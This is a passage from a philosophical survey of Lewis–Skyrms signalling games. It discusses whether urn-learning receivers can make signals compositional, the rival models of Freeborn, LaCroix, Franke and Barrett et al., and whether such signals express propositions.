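| Average information | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Success rate | 62.5% | 75% |

Before the change, both receivers got 2 bits from every pair and always succeeded. (If we used the frequencies with which the receiver now does each act, both averages would be about 0.19 bits lower, but the difference between them would still be half a bit.)

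LaCroix infers that the standard receiver treats each pair of signals as a single unit. Such a receiver lacks what Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called systematicity, which means that anyone who can entertain one thought can also entertain related ones. For example, someone who understands "pick up the book" but has never heard "put down" should still realise that "put down the book" has something to do with the book. LaCroix concludes that syntax alone cannot make signals compositional, because the sender also has to put the parts together and the receiver has to take them apart. LaCroix argues that a new learning rule won't achieve this unless the structure of the game also changes.

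### Receivers that learn from the parts

Freeborn agrees with LaCroix about the standard receiver but attributes the receiver's failure to the way its urns are organised. The receiver has an urn for "red dress" but none for "dress", so it can't learn what "dress" means by itself.

Freeborn's "minimalist" receiver has four urns instead, one each for "dress", "suit", "red" and "blue". When he succeeds after hearing "red" and "dress", he adds a ball for that act to both the "red" and "dress" urns. If he then chose by pooling the balls in those two urns, he would pick the red dress only half the time, because the "dress" urn contains about equal numbers of balls for the red dress and the blue dress, and the "red" urn contains about equal numbers for the red dress and the red suit.

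To solve this, Freeborn adds a rule that exaggerates differences between the acts. The receiver chooses each act with a probability proportional to e^(x/T), where x is the act's share of the pooled balls and e is about 2.718. A smaller T exaggerates the differences more. In this example the shares are ½, ¼, ¼ and 0, so if T is 0.05, the receiver chooses the red dress 98.7 per cent of the time.

The "generalist" receiver counts single signals, pairs of signals and the acts that succeeded after each. He normally chooses his act by the full pair, as the standard receiver does, so he reaches a signalling system just as often. When he hears an unfamiliar word, he can assume it is independent of the words he already knows, and so use what he has learned about "dress".

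Freeborn simulated these receivers and replaced one signal after 50,000 rounds. The standard receiver's average information fell by almost 1 bit. For the minimalist, and for a generalist that treated the new signal as independent, it fell by only about half a bit. That generalist then took longer to recover, because its urns were still full of balls from before the change.

The generalist's success depends on how it handles new signals. Freeborn also tried a version that starts every combination containing a new signal with equal counts, and it lost almost 1 bit, like the standard receiver. This version had learned the same things about "dress" as the original generalist but didn't use them. In the model, the receiver doesn't learn which of these rules to follow.

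Freeborn answers the complaint that such receivers have the solution built in by saying that they are more general learners, which could also learn relations such as "one or the other but not both". This is true of the generalist but not of the minimalist as described. Suppose the senders keep their words, but act 1 is now right for a red dress or a blue suit, and act 2 is right otherwise. Each word then goes with each act equally often, so adding up the balls for separate words doesn't help the minimalist choose an act. The generalist can learn the rule because it also keeps counts for pairs of words.

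These models show that LaCroix's result depends on what the receiver keeps track of. The states, signals, acts and payoffs are all the same as before, so LaCroix would have trouble replying that reorganising the urns changes the structure of the game. Until the new word appears, the generalist also responds to every pair exactly as the standard receiver does, so the signals carry the same information about the acts. Skyrms's measure, applied to established usage, can't distinguish a receiver who understands the parts from one who has memorised the combinations, so we have to see how they respond to something new.

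Franke had earlier proposed that learners generalise by similarity. In his model, a success with one pairing of state and signal also strengthens similar pairings to a lesser degree and weakens competing ones. A signal that combines A and B counts as similar to each. A sender who meets a new complex state therefore has some tendency to use a suitable combination, even if she has never sent it before.

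Freeborn objects that the result depends heavily on the measure of similarity, which the modeller supplies. He and LaCroix also disagree about how well Franke's receivers would cope with a lost word. Freeborn says the remaining part would keep its meaning, but LaCroix says the receiver would lose the information in any combination containing a new signal. The answer seems to depend on whether past successes with "dress" count towards combinations that didn't exist at the time.

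Another solution is to make each part useful on its own. *On the Evolution of Compositional Language* (Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms 2020) adds an executive sender, who decides which of two basic senders should speak, and an executive receiver, who guides the interpretation. Sometimes only one property matters, such as an animal's colour, and sending an unnecessary signal may reduce the payoff. The players therefore learn to use each part alone as well as in combination. LaCroix favours this approach, though he thinks the executives' ability to refer to parts of the simpler game matters more than syntax.

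People don't seem to have the standard receiver's difficulty. Freeborn cites experiments in which participants quickly settled on signals with reusable parts and worked out what new combinations meant. So the simplest urn model may explain how a single signal can acquire a use, but it is a poor guide to how people understand sentences.

### What does a proposition require?

On one common view, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and Skyrms needs nothing more. A perfect code for the two-state game divides the possibilities into those in which the sender uses A and those in which she doesn't. On this view, the structure is in the sentence rather than the proposition it expresses, so a signal without parts can express the same proposition. A single lantern in Boston's steeple would have had no subject or predicate, but under the code agreed with Revere it would have meant that the British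 were coming by land.

This view treats all logically equivalent statements as the same proposition, which is a well-known difficulty. "The professor is wearing a red dress" and "The professor is wearing neither a suit nor anything blue" pick out the same one of the four states. The equivalence is obvious here, but when two equivalent statements are more complicated, a person can believe one and doubt the other. Philosophers who want propositions to explain such differences usually give them structure. Huttegger describes propositions with a subject and a predicate as the standard way to explain what indicatives and imperatives mean, and he agrees with Harms that much animal communication doesn't have content of this kind.

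If propositions do need structure, Freeborn's receivers have only a little. They combine signals by finding the state that fits both, which Shane Steinert-Threlkeld calls trivial compositionality. "Not" works differently, because it changes the meaning of another word instead of adding a second description. Steinert-Threlkeld's *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World* (2016) gives senders a sign that works somewhat like "not", and finds that this sign helps simple learners communicate when there are many states. LaCroix points out that this model builds in much of the structure and is mainly about why compositional signals would be useful, not how they might arise. *Communication and Representation* takes the more optimistic view that Lewis's model can accommodate syntax naturally.

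One can also require that a proposition be available for inference. On Millikan's account, a receiver who had the pure report "state 1 obtains" could combine it with whatever he wanted. Suppose the urn receiver's urn for A contains 1,000 balls for act 1 and one for act 2, and then what he wants changes, so that act 2 becomes the right response to state 1. If he understood A as a report about the state and knew about the change, he could switch at once. But the urn receiver would hear A about a thousand times, on average, before he first drew act 2. He has learned a reliable response to state 1, but not a fact about the world that he can use for other purposes.

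Revere could have used a message from the steeple differently if his plans had changed. Anyone who thinks a proposition needs a user who can reason with it can say that this is why the lanterns could express one and signal A does not. A defender of Skyrms can reply that this requirement is about the receiver's abilities, not the signal's content. An eavesdropper who knew the code could take A as a report of state 1 and use it however she liked, even though the receiver can't. Both sides can agree about everything the players do and still disagree about whether a signal expresses a proposition to someone who cannot reason with it.
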